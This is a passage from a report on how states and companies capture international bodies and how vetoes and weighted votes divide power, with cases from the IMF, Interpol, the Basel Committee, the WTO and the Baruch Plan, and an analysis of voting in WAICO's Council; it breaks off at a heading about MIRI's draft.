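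Stone sorted the conditions on IMF loans from 1992 to 2002 into 19 categories and counted how many applied to each borrower. Countries that received a lot of American aid generally faced fewer, but the effect appeared only in countries at least as financially vulnerable as the average borrower. Among countries without American aid, vulnerability made no difference to the conditions. For capable governments in serious financial trouble, a large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) reduced the number of categories by a third. Some unmeasured difference between aid recipients and other borrowers might explain this pattern, but it is hard to think of one that would matter only when a country needed help from Washington.

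The same data are evidence against the idea that IMF staff are out of control. The staff did not demand more from countries that were desperate for money, and in ordinary cases they made policy with little interference. Stone concludes that when states delegate power to an organisation, capture by the strongest state is a greater danger than uncontrolled staff.

Other members tolerate the United States' privileged influence over the IMF because they share the IMF's general aims and because the United States might otherwise bypass it. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, warns that the arrangement breaks down if the leading state uses its privilege too often, and thinks the IMF has already lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. His theory also predicts that states will delegate little where their interests conflict for a long time, as in trade. Frontier AI probably resembles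 trade in this respect, so weaker states would have good reason to hesitate before giving an AI agency wide discretion.

Companies may benefit from this kind of state influence too. Dang and Stone, in *Multinational Banks and IMF Conditionality*, found that American companies made about 29 per cent more financial mergers and acquisitions in countries whose IMF programmes required financial reforms. The effect was much weaker for companies from elsewhere, and the size of American companies did not explain the difference. American banks may have helped to shape the conditions, or may just have been quicker to take advantage of them.

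### Interpol notices against opponents abroad

Governments can also misuse an international body in individual cases, without controlling its leadership. Interpol connects the police of 196 countries. It publishes Red Notices to request that police everywhere find and provisionally arrest someone a member country wants to extradite. Its constitution forbids it to take on political cases. But a government can accuse a critic of fraud or vandalism, and Interpol's staff then have to recognise that an ordinary-looking charge is politically motivated.

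Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had criticised a member of Bahrain's ruling family, had refugee status in Australia when he flew to Bangkok in November 2018. Thai police arrested him on an Interpol Red Notice that Bahrain had requested over the vandalism of a police station. Interpol withdrew it within days, because its policy protects refugees from the governments they have fled, but Thailand held him for more than two months.

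Interpol had already carried out its main reforms by then. Red Notices had grown from fewer than 3,000 a year in the mid-2000s to more than 13,000, partly because a new electronic system made requests much easier to submit. Interpol adopted its refugee policy in 2015 and later set up a team to check each notice before publication. Since 2017 its complaints commission, whose members are independent of Interpol's staff, has been able to order the deletion of a person's data. In a 2019 study for the European Parliament, Wandall, Suter and Ivan-Cucu found that the reforms had helped but that abuse continued.

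Some governments turned to "diffusions", alerts that a country sends to other members through Interpol's network. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Interpol stopped Russian police from sending diffusions directly and began checking them first. An AI agency that let governments report dangerous developers would also need to check those governments' accusations.

### Shipping companies in national delegations

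Companies often gain access to an international body through its member governments. InfluenceMap, which tracks corporate lobbying, reported in *Corporate Capture of the International Maritime Organization* (2017) that 31 per cent of the countries at a recent meeting of the organisation's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. Some small states let private firms run their shipping registers. The Marshall Islands' register, for example, is run by a company based in Virginia.

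These states also gain influence from the money they contribute, because members' contributions depend largely on the tonnage of the ships they register. Transparency International (2018) calculated that Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas together paid more than 40 per cent of members' contributions. However, neither organisation could show what these governments would have done without industry's help. A country that earns a lot from registering ships would probably resist expensive rules anyway.

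In 2025 the main pressure on the International Maritime Organization came from the United States government. In April the organization's environment committee voted 63 to 16 for a plan to make ships pay for some of their greenhouse gas emissions. The International Chamber of Shipping, the main shipowners' association, backed the plan. Before the final vote in October, the United States threatened governments that backed the plan, saying it could impose port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

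These threats were an open attempt to turn the organisation away from a goal it had set itself. They do not prove capture, because Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose the plan and nobody knows how many votes the threats changed. But a rule against company delegates would not have stopped the threats.

### Private bodies that write public rules

Private organisations write many of the world's technical rules. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission produce about 85 per cent of international product standards. Companies do not have to follow these standards, but WTO rules generally require governments to base their product regulations on them.

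For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies and found that the American ones tended to hear about proposals for international standards later and get their way less often. Most European countries have one national standards body that passes on news early and presents a common position, whereas the United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which are much harder to coordinate.

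Economic power cannot explain this difference, because the American and European markets are of similar size. American companies are also much better placed in accounting than in product standards, because the United States has a single national board for accounting standards, which fits well with the single international one. Büthe and Mattli mostly describe unequal influence rather than capture, since one side can prevail without corrupting a committee if the other side learns of the committee's plans too late.

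### How large banks shaped the Basel rules

The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and financial supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. At 8 per cent, a bank must fund $8 million of a $100 million loan with shareholders' money. If the bank may use its own model, and the resulting estimate of the loan's risk is half as high, it needs only $4 million.

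The Basel Committee began revising its rules in 1999 to make banking safer, partly in response to the Asian financial crisis. Its 2004 agreement, Basel II, let large banks use their own risk models much more widely. When American regulators tested the new rules on 26 banks, required capital fell by 15.5 per cent overall and by 26 per cent at the median bank.

In *From failure to failure* (2012), Lall blames the failure of Basel II on capture by large international banks, and thinks that Basel III, the reform that followed the 2008 crisis, fell far short of its aims for similar reasons. Large banks gained much more than small ones and banks in developing countries, which is hard to explain if the regulators had simply shared the banks' faith in risk models. In *Why Basel II failed and why any Basel III is doomed* (2009), Lall argues that timing decides who shapes financial rules. Large banks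 reached the regulators while the basic approach was still undecided, and their smaller competitors arrived when only details remained.

In a later study of the Basel Committee and another financial rule-maker, Lall (2015) traced this early access to personal ties with the technical experts who drafted the rules. Access did not always bring influence, and some private lobbying over Basel II made the rules stricter. The case for capture is therefore strong for particular rules but weaker for the Committee as a whole.

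### Who writes AI standards

A joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for much of the technical detail of the European Union's AI Act. For example, the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, and a standard can specify how to measure accuracy. Once the EU has formally accepted a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement.

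Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google all had people on it. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so these figures overstate the companies' direct power, but the national bodies vote on texts that the committee's experts have written. Consumer groups and trade unions receive EU money to take part but cannot vote.

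The CEN and CENELEC committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act missed its 2025 deadline. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Companies that dislike the rules gained from the delay. But the committee had about two years to write difficult standards for a new technology, and it might well have been late even if everyone had wanted it to succeed. Researchers could test for capture by comparing successive drafts with the comments that led to each change, but CEN and CENELEC do not generally publish those documents.

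The EU had independent experts, many of them academics, write a code of practice for the most capable general models. About 1,000 people and organisations could comment, and the models' developers had additional meetings with the drafters. When the code appeared in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign it and Meta refused. Because signing was voluntary, the companies could influence the text through the possibility that they would refuse to sign, as well as through their comments.

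### A formal place for technology companies

Some people would rather give AI companies an official role than try to keep them out. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman propose that companies take part in international summits and sign AI agreements alongside states. They argue that governments neither understand nor control AI well enough to regulate it alone, and that companies would be bound by rules they had helped to write. Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection at the time and now leads Microsoft's AI business, has an obvious interest in the idea.

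Under the proposal, companies would not have the same rights as states, some subjects would remain for governments alone, and states would keep a final veto. Scientists, trade unions and civil society groups would take part too. Bremmer and Suleyman also want a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the board that watches for global financial crises, with the power to take down an extremely dangerous model or direct national authorities to do so. They warn that companies might use their influence to capture governments, but say little about how to prevent it.

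A final veto is weak protection if companies have already chosen the options, as large banks did at Basel. The International Labour Organization has a stronger safeguard. Each member country sends four delegates, two from government, one from employers and one from workers, and each votes independently. Employers have had real power there since 1919, but organised workers oppose them with as many votes. AI companies have no comparable opponent, because their products might harm nearly everyone, and those people do not belong to any single organisation.

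Companies that are refused a seat can still take part through government delegations, as they have in shipping. An official seat would at least make their position public, but it would reduce their hidden influence only if governments also stopped including company employees in their delegations.

### How well the defences have worked

Stable funding makes it harder for one donor to threaten a body. The World Health Organization (WHO) used to get less than a fifth of its budget from compulsory membership fees and most of the rest from voluntary donations. In 2022 its members agreed to raise the fees gradually until they covered half of the core budget. The United States, one of the largest donors, announced its withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later, long before the change was complete. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Higher compulsory fees would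 have reduced the loss but not prevented it, since a state that leaves stops paying both fees and donations. China, which hosts WAICO, could gain similar leverage if it provides much of that body's funding.

Excluding an industry works best when regulators do not need its help. The WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests, and health officials can write good rules on smoking without its advice. But an AI agency could hardly evaluate an unreleased model without the developer's help. The agency could still refuse company money and bar its staff from owning shares in the companies they assess or going to work for them soon afterwards.

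Disclosure helps outsiders discover favouritism, but it may not stop it. The IMF began publishing its loan agreements in the late 1990s, which let Dreher and colleagues count the conditions in them. Governments kept giving favours even though anyone could see them, perhaps because each had a plausible economic justification.

There is better evidence for independent staff. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Ranjit Lall used donor governments' evaluations to compare the performance of 53 international organisations. Those whose staff could act without interference from governments tended to perform better, but formal independence made little difference. Staff gained independence in practice through technically complex work and partnerships with outside groups that would defend them. Good performance might itself earn an organisation more independence, so Lall used statistical methods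 meant to separate cause from effect and studied the UN's food agencies in detail. An AI agency's work would certainly be complex, but its most natural partners might be AI companies, which could help it resist governments and then expect something in return.

Rotating seats prevent a state from selling its vote indefinitely, but the Security Council's record shows that a state can still sell it during a two-year term. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that countries that give more aid are more likely to win election, so money may also affect who gets a seat. Dreher and colleagues doubt that changing who is represented would end such bargains, because it would only change who makes them.

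Outside review can uncover problems that an organisation's own staff have missed or preferred not to mention. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed groupthink and "intellectual capture" for the Fund's failure to foresee the 2008 financial crisis, but its report came out in 2011, more than two years after the crisis. Interpol's complaints commission can correct a decision that is still in force, although the person concerned may already be in prison. Reviewers of an AI agency would need access to the same models and test results as its staff, early enough for the agency to change its decision before a company released a dangerous system.

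## How vetoes and weighted votes divide power

A government that fears other states will capture an AI agency can ask for a veto over the agency's decisions. The veto would let the government block actions against it, but not force the agency to act. The government could also block changes that most other members wanted, so vetoes preserve the existing distribution of power.

### Why the status quo matters

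In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of political institutions around veto players, the people or groups whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change usually gets harder as the number of veto players grows and as their aims move further apart.

Suppose three governments must all agree to change an agency's budget, which is now $50 million. Their ideal budgets are $60 million, $80 million and $100 million, and each prefers whichever amount is closer to its ideal. The first government will accept a budget of up to $70 million, as will the others, so the budget can rise by up to $20 million. A fourth government that wanted $90 million would not change that limit, but one that wanted $40 million would block every increase. The government that writes the proposal also has an advantage, because it can choose the amount it likes best among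 those the others will accept.

Tsebelis argued that vetoes among politicians give officials and judges more freedom, because the politicians cannot agree to overrule them. For example, a single friendly government could protect the European Court's rulings by vetoing attempts to overturn them. A state that insists on a veto to keep an AI agency weak may therefore make the agency's staff more powerful, if the treaty lets them act without a vote.

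The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the main trade-off in choosing a voting rule in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Members of any group risk being outvoted on something that harms them. This risk falls as the required majority rises, and disappears if everyone must agree. But larger majorities take longer to assemble, and a few holdouts can demand favours for their consent. Buchanan and Tullock thought the best rule was the one that minimised the combined burden of harm from being outvoted and of delay and bargaining. A group might therefore require near-unanimity for decisions that could ruin a member and a simple majority for routine ones.

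Unanimity protects members from group decisions they oppose, but not from harm that the group fails to prevent. In *Political Argument* (1965), the philosopher Brian Barry imagined five people in a railway compartment with no sign about smoking. One smoker decides for everybody if all five must agree to ban smoking, and one non-smoker does if all five must agree to allow it. Similarly, a veto over stopping an AI training project would protect the state that runs it, while a veto over starting one would protect the states that fear it.

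### Counting the votes that matter

Many organisations give some members more votes than others. A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its voting power, which is how often its vote changes the outcome. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure this in 1965. List every possible combination of members voting yes, and keep the combinations that have enough votes to win. A member is critical to a winning combination if the combination would lose without it. The Banzhaf index is the number of combinations to which a member is critical, divided by the total of all members' counts:

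β<sub>i</sub> = η<sub>i</sub> / (η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + … + η<sub>n</sub>),

where η<sub>i</sub> is the count for member *i* and *n* is the number of members.

In the Council of the early European Economic Community, Luxembourg had almost 6 per cent of the votes but could never change the result of a weighted vote. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. The Mathematics Democracy Institute counts 42 cases in which a proposal would have failed without a particular member's support, with ten for each of the large countries, six each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and none for Luxembourg. Luxembourg still had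 a veto on subjects that required unanimity.

### Voting power in the Security Council

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. A winning combination therefore contains the five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members. There are 848 such combinations, and each permanent member is critical to all of them.

An elected member is critical only when exactly three other elected members vote yes, and there are 84 ways to choose three from the other nine. The counts for all fifteen members add up to 5 × 848 + 10 × 84, or 5,080. Each permanent member has 848 / 5,080 of the power, about 16.7 per cent, and each elected member has 84 / 5,080, about 1.7 per cent.

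The same counts show what the permanent members give up in exchange for their vetoes. The table compares the present rule with one requiring any nine of the fifteen votes, and treats every combination of votes as equally likely.

| | Present rule | Any nine votes, no vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that pass a resolution | 2.6% | 30.4% |
| How often a permanent member's vote decides | 5.2% | 18.3% |
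| How often an elected member's vote decides | 0.5% | 18.3% |
| Each permanent member's share of power | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Each elected member's share of power | 1.7% | 6.7% |

If no state had a veto in the UN Security Council, a permanent member's vote would decide the outcome more than three times as often as it does now. Under the present rule, each permanent member has a much larger share of the power, but the Council can do far less because any of the other four can also block a resolution. This arrangement suits a state that mainly wants to avoid orders from the Council better than one that wants the Council to act.

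In February 2022, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, although 11 members voted for the resolution. The veto protected Russia from the Council, but many states imposed their own sanctions. Russia could not have used its veto to make the Council support the invasion.

Each permanent member can also block the removal of its own veto, because an amendment to the UN Charter takes effect only if all five ratify it. In 1965 they accepted a larger Council but kept their vetoes. The number of elected members rose from six to ten, which increased the elected members' combined share of power from 9.5 to 16.5 per cent by Banzhaf's method.

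### What the index leaves out

Other indices give very different results for the same rule. Abe (2026) notes in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* that a permanent member of the UN Security Council has about 100 times the power of an elected one on the Shapley-Shubik index, 10 times on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times on the Deegan-Packel index.

The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often a member's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one at a time in random order. An elected member of the Security Council does this only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members, which happens in about 0.19 per cent of orders. The Deegan-Packel index counts only winning coalitions that would lose if any member left, and divides the credit equally within each. In the Security Council, every such coalition has five permanent and four elected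 members. A permanent member belongs to all of these coalitions and a given elected member to 40 per cent of them, so the permanent member's score is 2.5 times as high.

Abe warns that critics of a voting rule have an incentive to choose an index that makes power look concentrated, and its supporters have an incentive to choose one that makes power look dispersed. By Abe's own measure, which adds up the squares of the Deegan-Packel scores, power in the Council is about as concentrated as in a body of 12 equal members. That is hard to reconcile with Russia's ability to defeat a proposal that has 11 votes in favor. Someone worried about domination would learn more by asking first who can block a decision alone, and then who can get one passed.

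None of these calculations allows for abstention. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, which lets others act without its support. China and Russia both abstained in 2011 when the Council authorised military action in Libya, and the resolution passed with ten votes. An elected member's abstention, by contrast, has the same effect as a vote against, because a resolution needs nine votes in favour.

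The calculations also treat all alliances as equally likely. O'Neill (1996) adjusted the Shapley-Shubik index for likely alliances, using General Assembly votes from after the Soviet Union broke up. Permanent members with unusual positions, such as China, were especially powerful, and states without vetoes had almost no power. But O'Neill pointed out that a state doesn't need its own veto if a permanent member already votes as it wishes. A small ally of the United States may be safer from the Council than the index suggests.

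The index also leaves out money, so it cannot explain why elected members with 1.7 per cent of the power receive extra aid and easier loans.

### The American veto at the IMF

A state can have a veto even if no rule explicitly gives it one. The IMF gives its members votes largely in proportion to their quotas, which are their main financial contributions and roughly follow the size of their economies. The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Most daily decisions, such as approving a loan, need only half the votes. Major decisions need 85 per cent, so the United States is the only member that can block them alone.

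In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 IMF members in the Board of Governors, where each has a representative. The results for four members show how much the index depends on the required majority.

| Member | Share of votes | Share of power at 50% | Share of power at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
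| Japan | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |

When a proposal needs 50 per cent of the votes to pass, the United States has a considerably larger share of power than of votes. When it needs 85 per cent, the index appears to show the United States with no more power than Japan or China, because most combinations that reach 85 per cent only just do so and would fail without either Japan or the United States. But if the United States alone votes no, the others have 83.5 per cent and the proposal fails, whereas if Japan alone votes no, they have almost 94 per cent and it passes. Because the index averages over an enormous number of combinations, it gives very little weight to the case that matters most to Washington, in which only the United States votes no.

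Smaller members can block a major decision if enough of them cooperate. Japan, China and Germany could do so with their combined 17.5 per cent of the votes, but China, India, Russia and Brazil could not, as they have only 13.5 per cent.

Petróczy found that power would match votes most closely if decisions needed 58 or 60 per cent of the votes, depending on the measure. At 58 per cent, the United States would have 16.94 per cent of the power, close to its share of the votes. Petróczy suggests that thresholds are easier to change than votes, which are usually tied to other agreements. At the IMF, however, the founding agreement sets the 85 per cent rule. An IMF list of special majorities shows that amending the agreement requires three fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block any attempt to remove its veto. The amendment threshold was originally 80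 per cent, when the United States had more than 30 per cent of the votes. Members raised it to 85 per cent in the 1970s, as the American share approached 20 per cent.

Requiring three fifths of the members as well as 85 per cent of the votes gives smaller states some protection, because the largest economies cannot amend the agreement on their own. Smaller states still need the largest economy's support to pass an amendment.

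The IMF's latest attempt to increase its resources shows how one large member can hold up a decision. In December 2023, governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota (IMF, 2023). Members with at least 85 per cent of total quotas then had to consent in writing before the increase could take effect. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had done so (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2025). The United States was not among them, and the other members could not reach 85 per cent without it. In May 2026 the Fund extended the deadline by another six months, to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

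The American executive wanted the increase but needed permission from Congress. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that some Republicans thought the deal favoured China because it promised to reconsider quotas later. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was still seeking approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). An earlier reform, which gave China, Brazil and India larger shares, had waited for Congress from 2010 to 2015. Moravcsik argued that international bargaining often strengthens executives, but here the American veto gave a national legislature power over the finances of a worldwide body. Legislatures in most other countries lack comparable power because their governments' consent is not essential.

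Weighted votes can also preserve an old distribution of power after countries' economic weight has shifted. China's share of world output rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but its share of IMF votes is still about 6 per cent. Many observers see this as one reason China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. China has 26.4 per cent of the votes there. The bank's most important decisions need 75 per cent, so China has the same kind of veto that the United States has at the IMF.

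If an AI body based its votes on computing power, they would become outdated sooner than votes based on economic output, because shares of computing power can change much faster than shares of world output. Recalculating the votes every year would reward states for expanding their computing power faster than others, while fixing them would give rising powers a reason to set up a rival body.

### Consensus at the World Trade Organization

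At the other extreme, the WTO gives all 166 members a veto. It normally decides by consensus, meaning that no member present at the meeting formally objects. Its rules allow votes on many subjects when consensus fails, but members have hardly ever voted.

In February 2024, 126 members asked the WTO to adopt the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which they had negotiated to make foreign investment easier. Ninety of them were developing countries (Van den Bossche, 2025, *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*). The agreement would have bound only the countries that joined it, but members can add such an agreement to WTO law only by consensus, so India's objection blocked it. India opposed negotiations that some members had never approved, and wanted the WTO to deal first with older subjects that mattered to developing countries. The supporters tried repeatedly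 over the following year, but South Africa and Turkey joined India in blocking them.

Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body, thinks the agreement India blocked would not have harmed its interests, and he considers such blocking an abuse. But India's position has some logic. If any large group can add its own agreements to WTO law, rich members can pursue the subjects they care about and have less reason to bargain over farm subsidies or food reserves. India's veto over an agreement it need not join gives it leverage on those subjects.

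Groups of African, Caribbean and Pacific states called consensus "non-negotiable" in a debate that May, because it protects small and poor members. Singapore, Switzerland, The Gambia and six other members instead proposed "responsible consensus", under which members would consider the interests of the whole organisation. To make this more definite, China later suggested that a member that blocked a decision should have to explain why and keep negotiating, with a mediator if a large majority disagreed. For procedural matters, such as appointing judges, Van den Bossche would go further and consider a vote when a member abused its veto.

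Equal vetoes do not give members equal power, because blocking a deal hurts some members much more than others. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the political scientist Richard Steinberg, describes how the United States and the European Community ended the trade negotiations that created the WTO. They planned to withdraw from the old trade agreement and join the new organisation. Developing countries could accept the whole package, including patent rules that many disliked, or lose their legal guarantees of access to the two largest markets. They had a formal right to refuse, but using it could not preserve the old arrangement once the United States and the Community had left.

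Gu (2025), in *Remodel the World Trade Organization*, argues that consensus is not the problem. The World Bank also usually decides by consensus, but through a 25-member board that meets regularly and has delegated powers. Gu proposes that WTO members elect a board of about 20 and leave only the most important decisions to the full membership. This would probably make decisions easier, but most countries would have to rely on another country's representative. All 166 members would also have to agree to the change, including those that most value their vetoes.

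### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to create an international authority without a veto came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In its first resolution that January, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. The Assembly asked the commission to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and ensure that countries used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes.

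An American committee under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, prepared a plan with advisers led by David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer strongly influenced it. The advisers doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants if rival governments owned them. They proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, run the dangerous plants itself and license safer work such as research. Any government that operated or seized a dangerous plant would be openly breaking the rules. The plan set out no punishments, but the authority would spread its plants among countries so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have time to respond.

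President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the proposed authority but insisted on "condign punishment" for violations. He thought punishment would be an empty threat if a great power could veto it in the Security Council, so he wanted to remove the veto in these cases and keep it for everything else. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the commission on 14 June 1946.

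The plan would take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. Until then, other countries would open themselves to inspection while the United States kept its monopoly.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months of it taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. Committees would then work out how to share scientific knowledge and supervise the ban. The permanent members would keep their vetoes.

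Besides the loss of the veto, the Soviet Union objected to foreigners owning or managing part of its economy, and it expected the authority to have a majority friendly to the United States. An equal vote would have done little to reassure the Soviet government, since it could usually count on only one other member of the commission, Poland. The Banzhaf index would assign the same power to every member of a body with equal votes and no vetoes, but a member that always expects to be in the minority has almost no power.

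The American government found Gromyko's proposal just as hard to accept, because it would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. American atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, which began in July during the talks, did not reassure the Soviet government.

On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report based on the American plan. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. In 1947 Soviet negotiators accepted periodic international inspection of declared plants, but not international ownership or the loss of the veto over sanctions. The commission reported a deadlock in 1948, and that June the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution endorsing the majority's plan. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic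 bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Acheson later wrote that Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment added nothing useful and was almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse. In his view, only the United States could have punished the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders would read the clause as a threat of war. If Acheson was right, the United States gave up a chance of agreement for a power that would have had little practical use.

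David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) makes the veto look much less important. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, to restore the balance of power. Barton Bernstein, in a 1974 article on American atomic policy, blamed both governments because neither would take the risks the other required. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), add that cooperation became politically dangerous for Truman once the American public learned of Soviet atomic spies.

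The timing of Stalin's programme is strong evidence that removing Baruch's clause would not have been enough. The Soviet Union would still have had to admit foreign managers and inspectors while the United States kept its bombs. Changing the order of steps might have mattered more than changing the voting rule, but each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step.

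## Who would decide under the AI agreements drafted so far

The Baruch Plan never became a treaty, but its rules on voting and punishment show who would have controlled atomic energy under it. Three AI texts are detailed enough to analyze in the same way. One is WAICO's founding agreement, which states have already signed. The other two are drafts by researchers, one from MIRI for a halt to superintelligence and one by William MacAskill for an international project to build AGI. In WAICO, two thirds of the members voting at a meeting can decide. MIRI's draft requires the United States and China to agree, while MacAskill's plan lets the United States settle most questions alone.

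### The Council of WAICO

WAICO will have a Secretariat and a Council in which each member has one vote. The Council will decide by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide. No member, including China, will have a veto.

A meeting is valid only if two thirds of all members attend, which means 20 of the 29 original signatories. If all 20 vote, a decision needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes. Magliveras puts the number at 13, but that is only 65 per cent of 20. Fourteen is slightly less than half of 29, so a minority of members could decide for everyone if enough of the others stayed away.

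Eight more states signed after the ceremony, on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. If all of them ratify, 26 must attend a meeting to make a decision, and as few as 18 votes can carry it. Any 13 members could block a decision by voting against it at a full meeting, or by staying away, which would leave the meeting one member short of a quorum. The original signatories listed in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) include six former Soviet republics, among them Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. If they voted together, they would make up six of the 13 members needed to block a decision.

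WAICO may start work with far fewer members, because only three have to ratify the agreement. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian news service Vesti (2026) reported that Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China. With China and Russia counted, the agreement would need one more ratification.

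Magliveras worries that in a three-member WAICO, two members could hold a meeting and a single vote could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member abstained, because one vote out of two is less than the required two thirds. The larger problem is that the agreement leaves much for the Council to settle, including its rules of procedure, financial regulations and what each member pays. Magliveras also expects the Council to define its chair's powers. If China, Russia and one other state were the only members when the Council settled these matters, China and Russia would have exactly two thirds of the votes. States that joined later would need consensus or a two-thirds majority of their own to change the rules. The other founders can prevent this by ratifying soon.

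Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council may also consider each member's wealth. WAICO can accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could pay for a WAICO training centre, for example, unless enough other members objected. WAICO can also earn income from joint projects, which Magliveras takes to mean selling services.

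A member can leave after giving at least a year's notice, and must still pay what it owes. The notice period matters more if WAICO can impose binding rules on its members. Its functions cover only civilian AI and are mostly about coordination, such as training people and aligning technical standards. If WAICO can only coordinate, a member that lost a vote would have to put up with an unwelcome recommendation or a budget it disliked. But Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. If he is right, a rule that 18 states supported could bind 20 others for at least a year.

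### What China gains beyond its vote

China presents WAICO as an organisation of equals. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes it as a step towards multilateralism and a response to the Global South's calls to narrow the digital divide. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Beijing also wants it to promote a "fair and reasonable" system of global governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

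WAICO's voting rule supports this account. China has a veto at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but it will have only one of 38 votes in WAICO. Laos will also have one vote, which is a larger share than it has at the IMF.

Magliveras is more sceptical. He describes WAICO as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out, and cites a suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence the United Nations. If UN members ever negotiated an AI treaty, he thinks they could hardly ignore rules that WAICO had already written. China could gain this influence without extra votes by having a text ready when other governments had none.

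China also gains from having the headquarters in Shanghai. Its officials will be close to the Secretariat and can easily meet visiting delegations, much as American officials can at the IMF in Washington. Some of WAICO's tasks suit Chinese industry too. One is to support open-source AI, where Chinese companies publish many of the best models. Another is to match countries that need AI with members that can supply it. A health ministry that found a Chinese supplier this way and trained its staff on the supplier's system might find it expensive to switch later.

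China also spends money outside WAICO's budget. Xi Jinping has promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. If China chooses the recipients itself, it can reward friendly governments without asking the Council.

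So far, critics have shown that China has many opportunities to dominate WAICO, which is weaker evidence than a record of decisions in its favour. Once WAICO is working, researchers could test for favours, as they did for the Security Council, by checking whether members receive more Chinese projects when they vote with China. If WAICO's Council adopted a standard that large Chinese companies opposed, that would be some evidence against Chinese dominance. The United States has not joined, so no other member has an AI industry that could offer a real alternative to China's.

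### Two governments with vetoes in MIRI's draft

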